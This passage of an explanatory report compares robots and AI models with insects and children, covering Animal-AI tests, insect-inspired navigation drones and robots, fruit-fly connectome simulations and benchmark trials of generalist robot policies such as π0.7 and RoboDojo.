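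The models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and occasionally succeeded at three harder ones, but scored close to zero in most of the later levels. They never did better than the ten best competition entries, and the children clearly outperformed them wherever the models' scores were high enough to compare. After being shown a worked example, GPT-4o improved and reached the lower part of the children's range at getting around obstacles, but Gemini got worse at two of the three levels tested.

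Mecattaf and colleagues list several ways the set-up held the models back. A model that turned 180 degrees saw only the final view and could miss food it had swept past. Models were limited to 30 scripts per task, while children and competition programs could act at every step. Models often lined up with the food and narrowly missed it. They also started afresh on each task, while children learned from one task to the next. Some of the failures may come more from clumsy controls than from a poor grasp of the physical world.

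Animal psychologists have made this kind of mistake before. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), early experiments obscured dogs' ability to track hidden objects, and later ones with several independent measures suggest that they have it. But whatever a language model understands, it would still be a poor choice for controlling a robot if it can't steer well enough to reach food it can see.

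All three models date from the first half of 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the scores don't show how current models would do. Newer work on hidden objects has used other kinds of test. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a 300-question test of whether programs that generate video show objects persisting when something covers them and staying solid when they collide. They used human judgements to rate 14 such programs. These ratings rank the programs against each other, so they don't show whether any of them tracks a hidden object as well as a dog does.

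### The embodied Turing test

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed a much more demanding comparison, the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

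The proposal's roadmap starts with worms and continues through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Biologists have already recorded in detail how these animals behave, and for some they have also measured the muscles and bones and mapped the nervous system. Researchers would use this data to build the artificial animals and to score them. Zador and colleagues expected the first success to be the hardest. Animals share most of their basic skills and evolve new ones quickly, so they thought adapting a finished artificial animal to another species, perhaps even to humans, might be straightforward, but no one can check this until an artificial animal passes the test.

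In 2022 they wrote that no AI system was close to passing. Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem. *Articulated Animal AI* replaces the rolling ball with an agent that has limbs and must control its body while solving the task. Others have built simulated fruit flies using the fly's connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) makes the standard stricter by requiring that activity inside the model also be indistinguishable from recordings of real brains. A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference, which is easier when there are few recordings to compare. This stricter version is useful for explaining brains but doesn't matter for delegating work such as cleaning floors.

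The behavioural version has two weaknesses as a measure of progress. First, Zador and colleagues let each research group adapt the test to its own interests, though they also wanted standard challenges. Depending on who set the test, an artificial worm could pass by crawling towards food for a minute or only by getting through a whole life. Second, the test rewards imitating an animal's mistakes as well as its abilities. A desert ant normally runs away from its own nest entrance after an experimenter puts it there, so a robot ant that went straight in would fail the test even though it would be more useful.

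### From one skill to a whole day

The bee maze and the Animal-AI arena can show that a machine equals an animal or a child at one isolated skill. Machines had probably reached that level by 2021 for sorting small pictures, and by 2019 for fetching food in plain view. But each trial starts with the subject already in position and ends after one choice or a short search, and the next trial starts fresh whatever the result. An animal outdoors has to find its next task itself and live with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

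A single score can make an animal or machine seem less reliable than it is in practice, or more reliable. Suppose each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A bee that lands on the right picture 60% of the time will find the sugar within three landings 94% of the time, if she can keep trying. A machine that succeeds at 95% of its tasks will complete only about 36% of its days if each day consists of 20 such tasks in a row and it can't recover from a failure.

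## Robots and simulations built from insect nervous systems

Some researchers try to reach insect-level ability by copying insects. In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built Genghis, a six-legged walking robot that weighed about a kilogram. He gave it layers of simple insect-like reflexes, with no map and no central program to plan its steps, and tested each layer on the robot before adding the next. The lowest layers made it stand and swing its legs, and later ones let it climb over obstacles and follow warm objects such as people.

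Genghis could walk over uneven ground with very little computing power. But its reflexes responded only to what its sensors picked up at that moment, so it couldn't return to a place beyond their range, the way an ant can. New layers also became harder to design as they began to interfere with the old ones. In the 1990s Brooks turned to humanoid robots. Much of the later work on insect-like robots has dealt with memory for places, which Genghis lacked.

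### How an insect-derived navigator works

Bees and desert ants get home by combining path integration with a memory of what home looks like. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, built a small drone that does the same, and called the method Bee-Nav. It works in five steps:

1. A gyroscope measures the drone's turns, which gives its heading. This drifts over time, unlike an ant's compass, which takes its direction from the sky.
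2. A camera and a laser pointed at the ground give the drone's speed. The drone adds up speed and heading to keep track of the way home.
3. On a short learning flight near home, the drone takes panoramic pictures. A small neural network learns to match each picture to the direction and distance home, as given by path integration at that moment.
4. The drone flies out on its task and comes straight back by path integration.
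5. When path integration puts it at home, it is usually some way off. The network then works out the rest of the way from what the camera sees.

Nobody has to label the pictures by hand, because path integration provides the labels. It is accurate enough to do this on a short flight. It isn't after a long flight, but then the drone only needs it to reach the area that the network has learned.

Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 flights to find out how large that area must be. With the drone's actual errors, it had to cover 3.84% of the total flight area to catch 99% of the returning flights. Because a circle's area grows with the square of its radius, the radius had to be about a fifth of the flight radius. A drone that works up to 100 metres from home would therefore need to learn the area within 20 metres of home. A more accurate method with a magnetic compass would reduce the share to 0.24%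 and the radius to about five metres. Using rough estimates of insects' path-integration errors, the team got 3.4% for honeybees and 7.6% for desert ants, so the drone drifts about as much as these insects do.

Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, copied the insect's nervous system more closely. Their four-wheeled robot stores the way home in eight units, each tuned to a different compass direction. Its visual memory is modelled on the mushroom bodies and has eight output neurons that also represent directions. The directions from this memory fluctuated by 45 degrees on average within a tenth of a second. A model of the central complex, another part of the insect brain, reduced the average fluctuation to 14 degrees.

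The robot also controls its own learning. It compares the direction home given by path integration with the one given by its visual memory. When the two differ, it drives slowly in spirals, often turns a full circle to take pictures, and goes back early. As the difference shrinks, its trips get longer and straighter, as an ant's do. In the team's earlier simulations, changing the surroundings made the two directions differ again, and learning restarted.

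### Outdoor trials

Misiek and colleagues tested the robot on grass at the University of Sussex over two cloudy days in August 2026. They trained it from scratch six times, with 44 learning walks of about two minutes each. They also ran 54 homing tests, in which they put the robot down 12 metres from its "nest", switched off path integration and let it search for at least 90 seconds. In the first test, the centre of the search was on average 13.9 metres from the nest, farther than the starting point. From the fifth test on, the average was 1.8 metres.

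Path integration brought the robot back to within 2.1 metres of the nest on average, after walks averaging 52 metres. The worst error was eight metres. Misiek and colleagues compare this with a median error of 5.9 metres for desert ants after a 50-metre path. But the robot is about 50 centimetres wide and an ant is about a centimetre long, so the robot travelled roughly 100 times its width and the ant 5,000 times its length. The robot also looped near the nest, reaching about 15 metres away on a typical later walk. An ant's uncertainty grows much more with its distance from home than with the length of its path, so the ants may have had the harder task.

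The robot relied heavily on the experimenter, who after every walk carried it to the test position and back, reset its path integration and pressed a button to store the new memories. Rain and computer restarts cut some runs short. No run lasted more than an hour, so the trial doesn't show whether the memories would still work the next morning in different light.

Bee-Nav covered longer distances. In a 10-by-10-metre indoor arena, all 48 visual homing flights ended within half a metre of home. The full method, with outward flights of 30 to 110 metres, succeeded every time in a small indoor area, a large one, one with obstacles, and a small outdoor area. On an open test ground, with outward flights of 200 to 330 metres, it succeeded on four of five flights in light wind and two of four in strong wind. The paper also mentions flights of "up to 600 m away", but the drone flew home along a straight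 path of about 150 metres, so most of the 600 metres came from a winding outward route.

Ou and colleagues tested the full method in only four or five flights per setting, so these success rates are rough. The honeybees that Degen's team tested also did much worse in bad weather, but unlike the drone, they had no outward journey to integrate.

On the open test ground, the team also helped the drone by putting objects on the grass as landmarks. They mostly trained the network on a laptop after the learning flight, although training on board worked in the small arena. The drone can't yet recognise its base, land on it precisely or search for it systematically after a miss. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the algorithm interesting but "not strikingly original". By 2000, roboticists had tested path integration and visual homing separately on a desert robot, Sahabot 2.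 Bee-Nav's main advance is to combine them in one flight.

### The case for copying insects

Guido de Croon, the senior researcher on Bee-Nav, had made the general case for insect-inspired AI in *Science Robotics* in 2022, with three co-authors. As the University of Sheffield summarised it, they argued that insects cope with complex and hostile surroundings by using minimal solutions, and that these have three sources:

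- The body and its sensors do part of the work, which leaves less for the brain.
- Animals move in ways that make the brain's task easier. A bee that turns to face the hive on her first flight is a good example.
- Each kind of computation runs on hardware that suits it.

They also objected that deep learning treats every problem, including control, as one of perception.

Bee-Nav gives this case some support. Its larger network takes up 42 kilobytes, while precise maps of modestly sized places take hundreds of megabytes. Bee-Nav needs less memory partly because it can only return to one home, whereas a robot with a map can plan a route to any point on it. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the job consists of going out and coming back.

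Co-author James Marshall is also chief scientific officer of Opteran, a company that grew out of Sheffield's research and sells the approach. In the university's announcement, Opteran claims advances in steadying camera images, avoiding moving obstacles, navigation and decision-making. It also claims "unrivalled" speed, size, weight, power use and cost. The announcement gives no distances, failure rates or comparisons with rival products. Until Opteran publishes such figures, the Delft and Sussex trials are better evidence of what insect-derived navigation can do.

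### The fruit fly's wiring as a program

Other researchers start from the whole nervous system. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring into a running model, which they described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron in it has a voltage *v* that follows a simple rule:

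*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

Here *g* is the input from other neurons, *v*₀ is the resting voltage and *τ* sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When *v* passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a connection is the number of its synapses times a fixed weight, and the predicted chemical transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes.

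Models like this are useful to biologists even without a body. Srini Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told Michigan Public (2024) that a similar model of the fly's visual system lets researchers make a guess about how the brain works before anyone takes a measurement.

Simulated bodies came from separate projects. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, built NeuroMechFly and added virtual eyes and antennae in the second version, according to its article *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*. Janelia's own virtual fly walks and flies realistically, but its skill comes from a network that the team trained to mimic recordings of real flies and then used to control the body, according to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*.

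### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes the more modest claim that the team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed signals from the virtual senses to the brain model and read the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body.

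The brain model sent commands roughly equivalent to "forward", "left" or "groom" to controllers that could already produce walking and grooming, and those controllers moved the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. They called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it barely influenced behaviour, and wrote that learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

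*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the episode, argues that a short script could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to translate between them, and the fly still walked, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

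Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Transmitter says Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. Either way, the walking is not evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria.

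### What the wiring does by itself

Eon's brain model left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist, compared maps of the brain alone to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. She helped produce a connectome of a female fly that includes both brain and nerve cord, and there is now one of a male too.

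In the preprint *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both connectomes in simulated bodies and labelled everything that did not come from the wiring. Several behaviours needed no engineered controller. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted. In the male, a dark disc growing on one side set off the neurons that trigger escape.

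To check that these results depended on the wiring, Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections. The feeding neuron stopped firing when the shuffle covered the whole nervous system, but kept firing when the shuffle only exchanged partners within each cell type. Most comparisons set the real network against five shuffled ones, so the real one had a one-in-three chance of scoring highest or lowest by luck. A single result of this kind is therefore weak evidence. Results that recur in both flies and under several kinds of shuffling are stronger evidence.

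The connectome alone did not make the fly stand, walk on six legs or fly stably. Its body stayed as low as a limp one, and it tipped over when all six legs were on the ground. In the air, it tilted past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. It walked only with an added walking controller and flew only with a trained flight program, though signals from the connectome could steer both. Nearly forty years earlier, Brooks had made a six-legged robot walk with hand-built reflexes.

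This doesn't mean that a fly's nervous system lacks the circuits for walking. A synapse count is only a rough guide to a connection's strength, and connectomes leave out most of the direct electrical links between neurons, the chemicals that adjust their activity, and changes due to learning. The simulated body may also respond differently from a real one. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead uses the connectome as the structure of the movement controller itself. Given Brunton's experiment, researchers need to compare such a controller with a random network before treating its walking as evidence that the wiring helps.

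Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which had found food by smell; that group had reported that shuffled networks couldn't. In the rebuild, the intact fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 food sources, and a shuffled one reached 6.2. But a hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, and the network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the rule applied. The intact fly did no better than a random walk without the rule, and the shuffled fly did as well as the intact one when the number was fixed at the same value for both.

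When Muñoz Arias replaced the simulated muscles with motors, springs and artificial muscles, the leg still resisted a push in 39 of 40 set-ups. Insect reflexes may therefore transfer to machines fairly easily, but engineers would still have to supply the coordination.

### Insect-sized bodies and steered cockroaches

The Delft drone is small, but its computer alone, a Raspberry Pi 4, weighs about 46 grams, as much as several hundred honeybees. Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees* points out that insect-sized drones can't carry complex navigation systems. Ou and colleagues think their networks could run on much simpler chips, but they haven't flown one on an insect-sized drone.

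Power is an even bigger problem than computing. In January 2025 Kevin Chen's group at MIT reported a flapping-wing robot of about three quarters of a gram that hovered for nearly 17 minutes. It got its power through a wire, and outside cameras and an outside computer kept it stable. In 2024 a Chinese team flew a four-gram machine for an hour on sunlight alone, but it had no navigation system. A foraging bee carries her own fuel, senses and brain, and collects more fuel on the way.

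Some engineers use a living insect instead of imitating one. They fit a cockroach with a small electronic backpack and stimulate its antennae or other sense organs, which makes it turn as if it had touched something. The animal supplies the legs, the balance and the energy. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Singapore sent ten such cockroaches to help search collapsed buildings.

These hybrids suggest that, at this size, choosing a direction is easier to engineer than a body that can squeeze through rubble, regain its footing and run for hours on a little food. A cockroach is also cheap enough to lose. But it can tire, stop responding to the signals or die, so the operator can't send it off and assume it will finish the job.

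### Scoring against the checklist

Yang, who worked on the connectome that includes the nerve cord, said in *A complete map of a fruit fly's nervous system* that even the best robots and AI agents can't do everything a fly does. The checklist of insect abilities shows where the machines in this section fall short. Its entries come from different machines, and no single machine combines them.

| Ability | Closest result | What is missing |
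|---|---|---|
| Learns a new place in ten minutes or less | The Sussex robot searched within about 2 metres of its nest after a few two-minute walks | Tests from farther than 12 metres |
| Tracks the way back over 100 metres | An earlier flying robot cited by Ou and colleagues drifted 1.5 metres per 100, about one degree | Little, on this measure |
| Notices a miss and searches more widely | The Sussex robot starts a search where it expects the nest | A search that widens with uncertainty |
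| Recognises its own base | None | Bee-Nav can't yet do this |
| Finds what it needs in unlisted places | Simulated flies reached food by smell | The skill came from a hand-written rule |
| Applies rules to new objects and learns from demonstration | None | Any test |
| Relearns after its base moves | Misiek and colleagues showed renewed learning in simulation when the surroundings changed | A test on the real robot |
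| Copes with wind and changing light | Bee-Nav succeeded on two of four flights in strong wind | Enough flights to give a reliable failure rate |
| Computes on board and collects its own energy | Bee-Nav runs its network on board | Collecting energy |
| Works for weeks without rescue | The Sussex robot recorded under three hours in total | Almost all of it |

Ou and colleagues suggest using drones like theirs to monitor crops in greenhouses or track stock in warehouses. These jobs need only a few of these abilities, because the owner can choose a base with clear landmarks, keep the wind out and install a charger. If engineers add reliable docking and a search routine for when the drone misses its landing, people could delegate the work to a drone that has far fewer abilities than a bee.

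## Trials of general-purpose robots in unfamiliar places

Robot builders who copy insects tend to start with one ability, such as finding the way home. Other laboratories and companies are building generalist robot policies, often called vision-language-action models. Each is a single trained model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements for many tasks. These models mostly control arms and grippers for jobs such as folding laundry, packing bags and clearing tables.

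Trials of general-purpose robots show how well they cope with rooms, objects and instructions that nobody prepared them for, and delegating work in open environments depends on that ability. The trials can't show that a machine has matched an insect, because insects don't do tasks such as folding laundry. In tests from 2026, success rates on unfamiliar tasks ranged from below 2% to 80%, depending on the model, who chose the tasks and how far the tasks were from the training data.

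### How a generalist policy learns and moves

The company Physical Intelligence announced a policy called π0.7 in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model with about five billion adjustable weights. About four billion are in a network already trained on pictures and text, and another 860 million are in a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces the movements.

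The company trained π0.7 largely on recordings of robots at work. In some recordings a person controls the robot by teleoperation, and in others an earlier model works alone, sometimes badly. The training data also include videos of people doing tasks, and pictures and text from the web. For each moment in a robot recording, the model has to predict what the robot did next. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of

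log *p*(*a* | *o*, *C*)

as large as possible, at least approximately. Here *a* is the next stretch of recorded movement, *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors have just registered, and *C* is the context, which includes the instruction. The model therefore learns to give a high probability to whatever the robot in the recording actually did.

Copying bad recordings would normally teach a robot bad habits. To prevent this, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its length, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask it for grade 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. They tested the labels by training eight versions of the model on better and worse sets of laundry recordings. The model kept improving as they added poorer recordings with labels, but adding them without labels could make it worse.

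A robot running π0.7 repeats the following cycle:

1. A planning model turns the task, such as "clean the kitchen", into a next step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can give these steps instead.
2. If the operators switch it on, an image generator draws what the cameras should see once the step is complete.
3. The model takes in up to four camera views, each with up to six frames at one-second intervals, and the positions of the robot's joints.
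4. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 small movements. On most of the company's robots this is one second of motion.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements, and the model then predicts again from new images.

### π0.7 in new kitchens and on a new robot

Physical Intelligence tested its own model, π0.7, on tasks the company had chosen. For one test, the team took robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, such as tidying things away, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed a large share of the instructions and did much better than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

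That measure scores each instruction separately, so it is more lenient than counting only fully completed sequences. If a robot followed 90% of instructions and its errors were independent, it would complete six in a row only 53% of the time.

The team also tested whether the model was following instructions or just repeating what it had seen in training. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did far better than the earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite direction, but only with the generated pictures.

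New appliances were harder. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, describes a robot that was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then trained the planning model on these coaching sessions, and the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with a coach.

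Coaching saves a lot of work because nobody has to record new movements for each appliance. But the coach has to watch the robot and direct every step, so the task is not delegated until the planning model has learned it. Each new appliance may need its own coaching sessions.

It's also unclear how new the air fryer was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot pushed an air fryer shut, and some related ones in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks the model has never seen. The published results may therefore be too optimistic a guide to how the robot will do with an appliance that really is new, although a buyer may not mind where a skill came from as long as the robot has it.

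The clearest result comes from folding shirts. The company had recorded most of its laundry folding on a small two-armed robot and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to steer. With the help of generated pictures, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, whereas people operating the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper.

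For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the UR5e to fold shirts. They had never done this before and got no practice. They made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (Thirty attempts can't give exactly 80.6%, so the paper must leave out some step in calculating the average.) With so few attempts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. They would probably also improve with practice.

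The operators had completed more of the task, on average, when they failed than the model had when it failed. Only a full score counted as a success, but failed attempts could earn partial points. The model averaged 85.6% of the available points over all attempts, which means its failed attempts earned only about 28%. The operators averaged 90.9%, which puts their failed attempts at about 53%.

According to Ai and colleagues' summary of the results, success rates are often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At the lower rates, a household robot would fail at 20% to 40% of its unfamiliar jobs.

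### RoboDojo and X2Real

Other groups have published much lower figures for other models. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for generalist policies that academic partners and a non-profit foundation run without commercial funding. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones. Before the test, each policy trains on 100 demonstrations of every task except a group of simulated tasks meant to be new.

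In the simulated part, Chen and colleagues tested 30 policies, most of them with 150 attempts per task. Three human experts, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, did the same tasks in virtual reality within the same time limits.

| Simulated tasks | What they require | Best policy's success rate | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Doing a familiar task in familiar and altered scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% |
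| Precision | Small, exact movements, such as inserting tubes into holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | Many steps that depend on each other | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | Acting on something that is no longer visible | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | Using familiar skills for new instructions | 1.7% | 79.8% |

The best-policy results in the table come from more than one policy. The best policy overall, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the human operators. On a score that gives credit for partial progress, it got 13.1 out of 100 and the operators got 80.4.

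In half of the generalization trials, the simulated scene looked as it had in training. In the other half, Chen and colleagues changed the background, lighting and objects, and scattered up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 22.0 in the familiar scenes to 1.6 in the changed ones. Spatial Forcing, a policy with extra training in three-dimensional layout, held up best among the leaders, but its score still fell from 21.3 to 7.0. Because all the changes were made at once, it is impossible to tell from this test which of them lowered the scores.

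The physical part used three types of two-armed robot. Each of ten policies made ten attempts at each task, and three evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which policy they were watching. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 23 of 180 attempts (12.8%). Eleven of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. Human operators using the same robots succeeded every time.

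These operators had more than 1,500 hours of experience and had helped to record the demonstrations, so a beginner would do worse. But their results show that the arms and grippers are good enough for the tasks, and that the policies controlling them are not. The policies fell short even with demonstrations of each task, fixed cameras, steady lighting and a person to put everything back in place between attempts.

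Several things could explain why π0.5 did so much worse here than π0.7 did in its maker's tests. π0.7 is a newer model and wasn't in the results, which Chen and colleagues froze on 3 July 2026. Newer versions have improved quickly on these tasks before, since the original π0 succeeded in only 1.7% of the physical attempts. Chen and colleagues also picked tasks to expose weaknesses, whereas Physical Intelligence picked tasks to show what its model could do, on robots it knew well. An independent run of π0.7 on the RoboDojo tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

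The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), published in September by the robotics company X Square Robot, describes another simulated test, covering 44 tasks and four policies. The team recorded the demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth and did not use these scenes for testing. The best policy succeeded in 53.9% of attempts in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. The gap was especially large on tasks that needed memory, fine movements or an understanding of language.

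X Square Robot adjusted the simulation to match its real robots. For one model trained only on real data, the simulated and real scores tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.84. A policy that scores 34% in the simulation could still succeed more or less often than that in a real workplace.

The absolute success rates in these tests depend as much on the tasks as on the robots. X2Real supplied 300 demonstrations for each tabletop task, three times as many as RoboDojo, and used different tasks. The change in success rate from familiar to unfamiliar conditions is more informative, although each group defined "unfamiliar" differently.

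| Test | Setting | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, by its maker | Real robots | Often above 90% success | 60–80% success |
| X2Real, best policy | Simulated | 53.9% success | 34.3% success |
| RoboDojo, Spatial Forcing | Simulated | Score of 21.3 | Score of 7.0 |

Every policy in this table got worse, by anywhere from perhaps a tenth to two thirds. A buyer can't assume that a robot that works well in a demonstration will do nearly as well at home, or tell in advance how much worse it will do.

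### Why partial progress so seldom becomes success

Policies often complete part of a task and then fail. In the physical RoboDojo trials, π0.5 averaged 28 points out of 100 for filling a pen holder but never finished the task.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a task has six steps, and a robot completes each step 70% of the time but can't go on after a failure. It will finish the task in about 12% of attempts, but its average progress score will be about 34%. Progress scores therefore make a robot look more capable than it would to someone who wants the job finished.

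π0.5 did worse than this example suggests. It averaged 22.9 points over all 18 physical tasks, and 12.8 of those points came from attempts that succeeded. Its failed attempts must have earned only about 12 points each. Some of them got a long way, but the typical failure came early, so it would be wrong to picture most of these attempts as near misses.

In recordings of a simulated task with a key, many policies failed to pass the key from one gripper to the other, or to line it up, but still made the movement for inserting it. They did not recover because they followed the usual sequence without checking whether the previous step had worked. Chen and colleagues also saw grippers shake, repeat useless movements and lose control when they touched something. In the memory tasks, one policy was designed to store what it had seen, but it often failed because it then handled the objects badly.

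A likely cause is that demonstrations mostly show successful attempts. A hundred demonstrations of skilled operators inserting a key include few examples of what to do after dropping it. Chen and colleagues recommend training on recovery from mistakes. π0.7's training data include failed attempts and cases where a person stepped in to correct the robot, which may be one reason it does better than earlier models.

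Noticing that an action has failed is one of the abilities on the insect checklist. A robot that keeps pushing as if it still held the key is well short of that, even if its gripper can do things no ant could. The trials are also more forgiving than a workplace, because the table was reset between attempts and a robot never had to deal with the mess from its last failure. With π0.5, all 180 physical attempts took about 3.4 hours including resets, or about a minute each.

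Some policies would also be unsafe to run unsupervised. DM0 scored zero on every task and moved so erratically on the physical robots that people had to watch it closely or intervene. In a home, the possibility that it might hit something would be a bigger concern than its failure at the tasks.

### Marshall and Barron's "facsimile" of autonomy

Marshall and Barron argue that transformers can give a robot only a "facsimile" of autonomy. Marshall's job at Opteran gives him a commercial interest in the answer. The two claim that transformers need too much data, need too much computation, fail outside their training data, and lack a model of the world. The results from 2026 support some of these claims more than others.

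Generalist policies still need a great deal of data. The RoboDojo policies were unreliable even after a hundred demonstrations per task, on top of whatever general training they already had. But π0.7 folded shirts on a robot for which it had no folding data, and learned to use an air fryer from spoken coaching. Once a company has paid for the large dataset, adding a task may be fairly cheap. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, because removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Evolution "pretrained" bees, so needing a lot of training up front doesn't in itself set robots apart.

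These robots do need heavy computation. π0.7 and its planning model run on an H100 data-centre chip, and the image generator uses four H100s and takes 1.25 seconds to produce its pictures. In the RoboDojo trials, π0.5 ran on a server with a single graphics card, connected to the robot over a local network. This would be impractical for an insect-sized drone, but a robot in a laundry has mains power and a network connection. Heavy computation makes the robot more expensive and dependent on that connection, but it doesn't require a person to intervene, so it has little bearing on autonomy.

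Their strongest point is that robots fail outside the training data. Success rates dropped in every test above, and in RoboDojo new instructions reduced success to almost zero. Insects also fail outside familiar conditions, but a robot in a home or shop will meet new lighting, clutter and objects every day. The size of the drop varies so much between tests, though, that it looks more like a weakness engineers can reduce than a fixed limit of transformers.

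**World models.** This part of the argument is out of date because some robots now have world models, though having one hasn't made them reliable. π0.7's image generator is a limited world model that predicts what the scene should look like after the next step, and the robot needed it for the microwave task. Several RoboDojo policies also learn by predicting future images, but the best of these in the overall ranking, X-WAM, succeeded in only 3.8% of simulated attempts. Chen and colleagues think that such prediction helps a policy keep track of a changing scene but doesn't ensure that it can recall something that has disappeared from view. Marshall and Barron could reply that an animal's grasp of its surroundings involves much more than predicting the next image.

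The results support Marshall and Barron's doubts about how present robots behave in unfamiliar places, but they don't show that transformers cause the problem. RoboDojo did not include an insect-inspired controller, and the machines modelled on insect brains have never been tested on packing a bag or stacking bowls. The word "facsimile" also suggests a difference that would remain even if the robot worked perfectly, but that difference wouldn't matter to someone who just wants a robot to fold the laundry every time without help.

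### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who built the walking robot Genghis, argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity, because people handle things largely by touch and the robots' training data contain almost no information about touch. If he is right, training on more video would not help.

For its "Robot Olympics" of December 2025, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its π0.6 model, giving it extra training on each task, for household challenges such as making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out and driving through a self-closing door. π0.7 later came close to the fine-tuned models without the extra training, and it also peeled vegetables and sliced a courgette. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers, and π0.7 received only camera images and joint positions. The joint positions give some indication of contact, since a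 gripper that stops closing has probably touched something.

These robots were not humanoids, and making a sandwich requires only some of what a human hand can do. Ai and colleagues scored these tasks by partial progress, so the results don't show how often the robot finished. But they do show that cameras alone are enough for some jobs that people do partly by feel.

Cameras haven't been enough so far for some tasks in RoboDojo. None of the ten policies earned any points for plugging in a charger, while π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute many failures on precise tasks to poor control during contact, which is roughly what Brooks would expect.

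The human operators' results complicate his argument. They controlled the robot by moving a second arm that it copied, and they plugged in the charger every time without touching it. Fingertip touch therefore can't be essential while plugging it in, although the operators had a lifetime of experience touching things and may have felt some resistance through the arm. In the simulated tasks, which they did in virtual reality, precision was their weakest category, at 64%. Touch may matter more for learning such skills than for carrying them out, or clever use of cameras may partly replace it. Until robots get better at tight fits, handling bowls and laundry is more promising work to delegate than inserting plugs and connectors.

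## What delegating work requires

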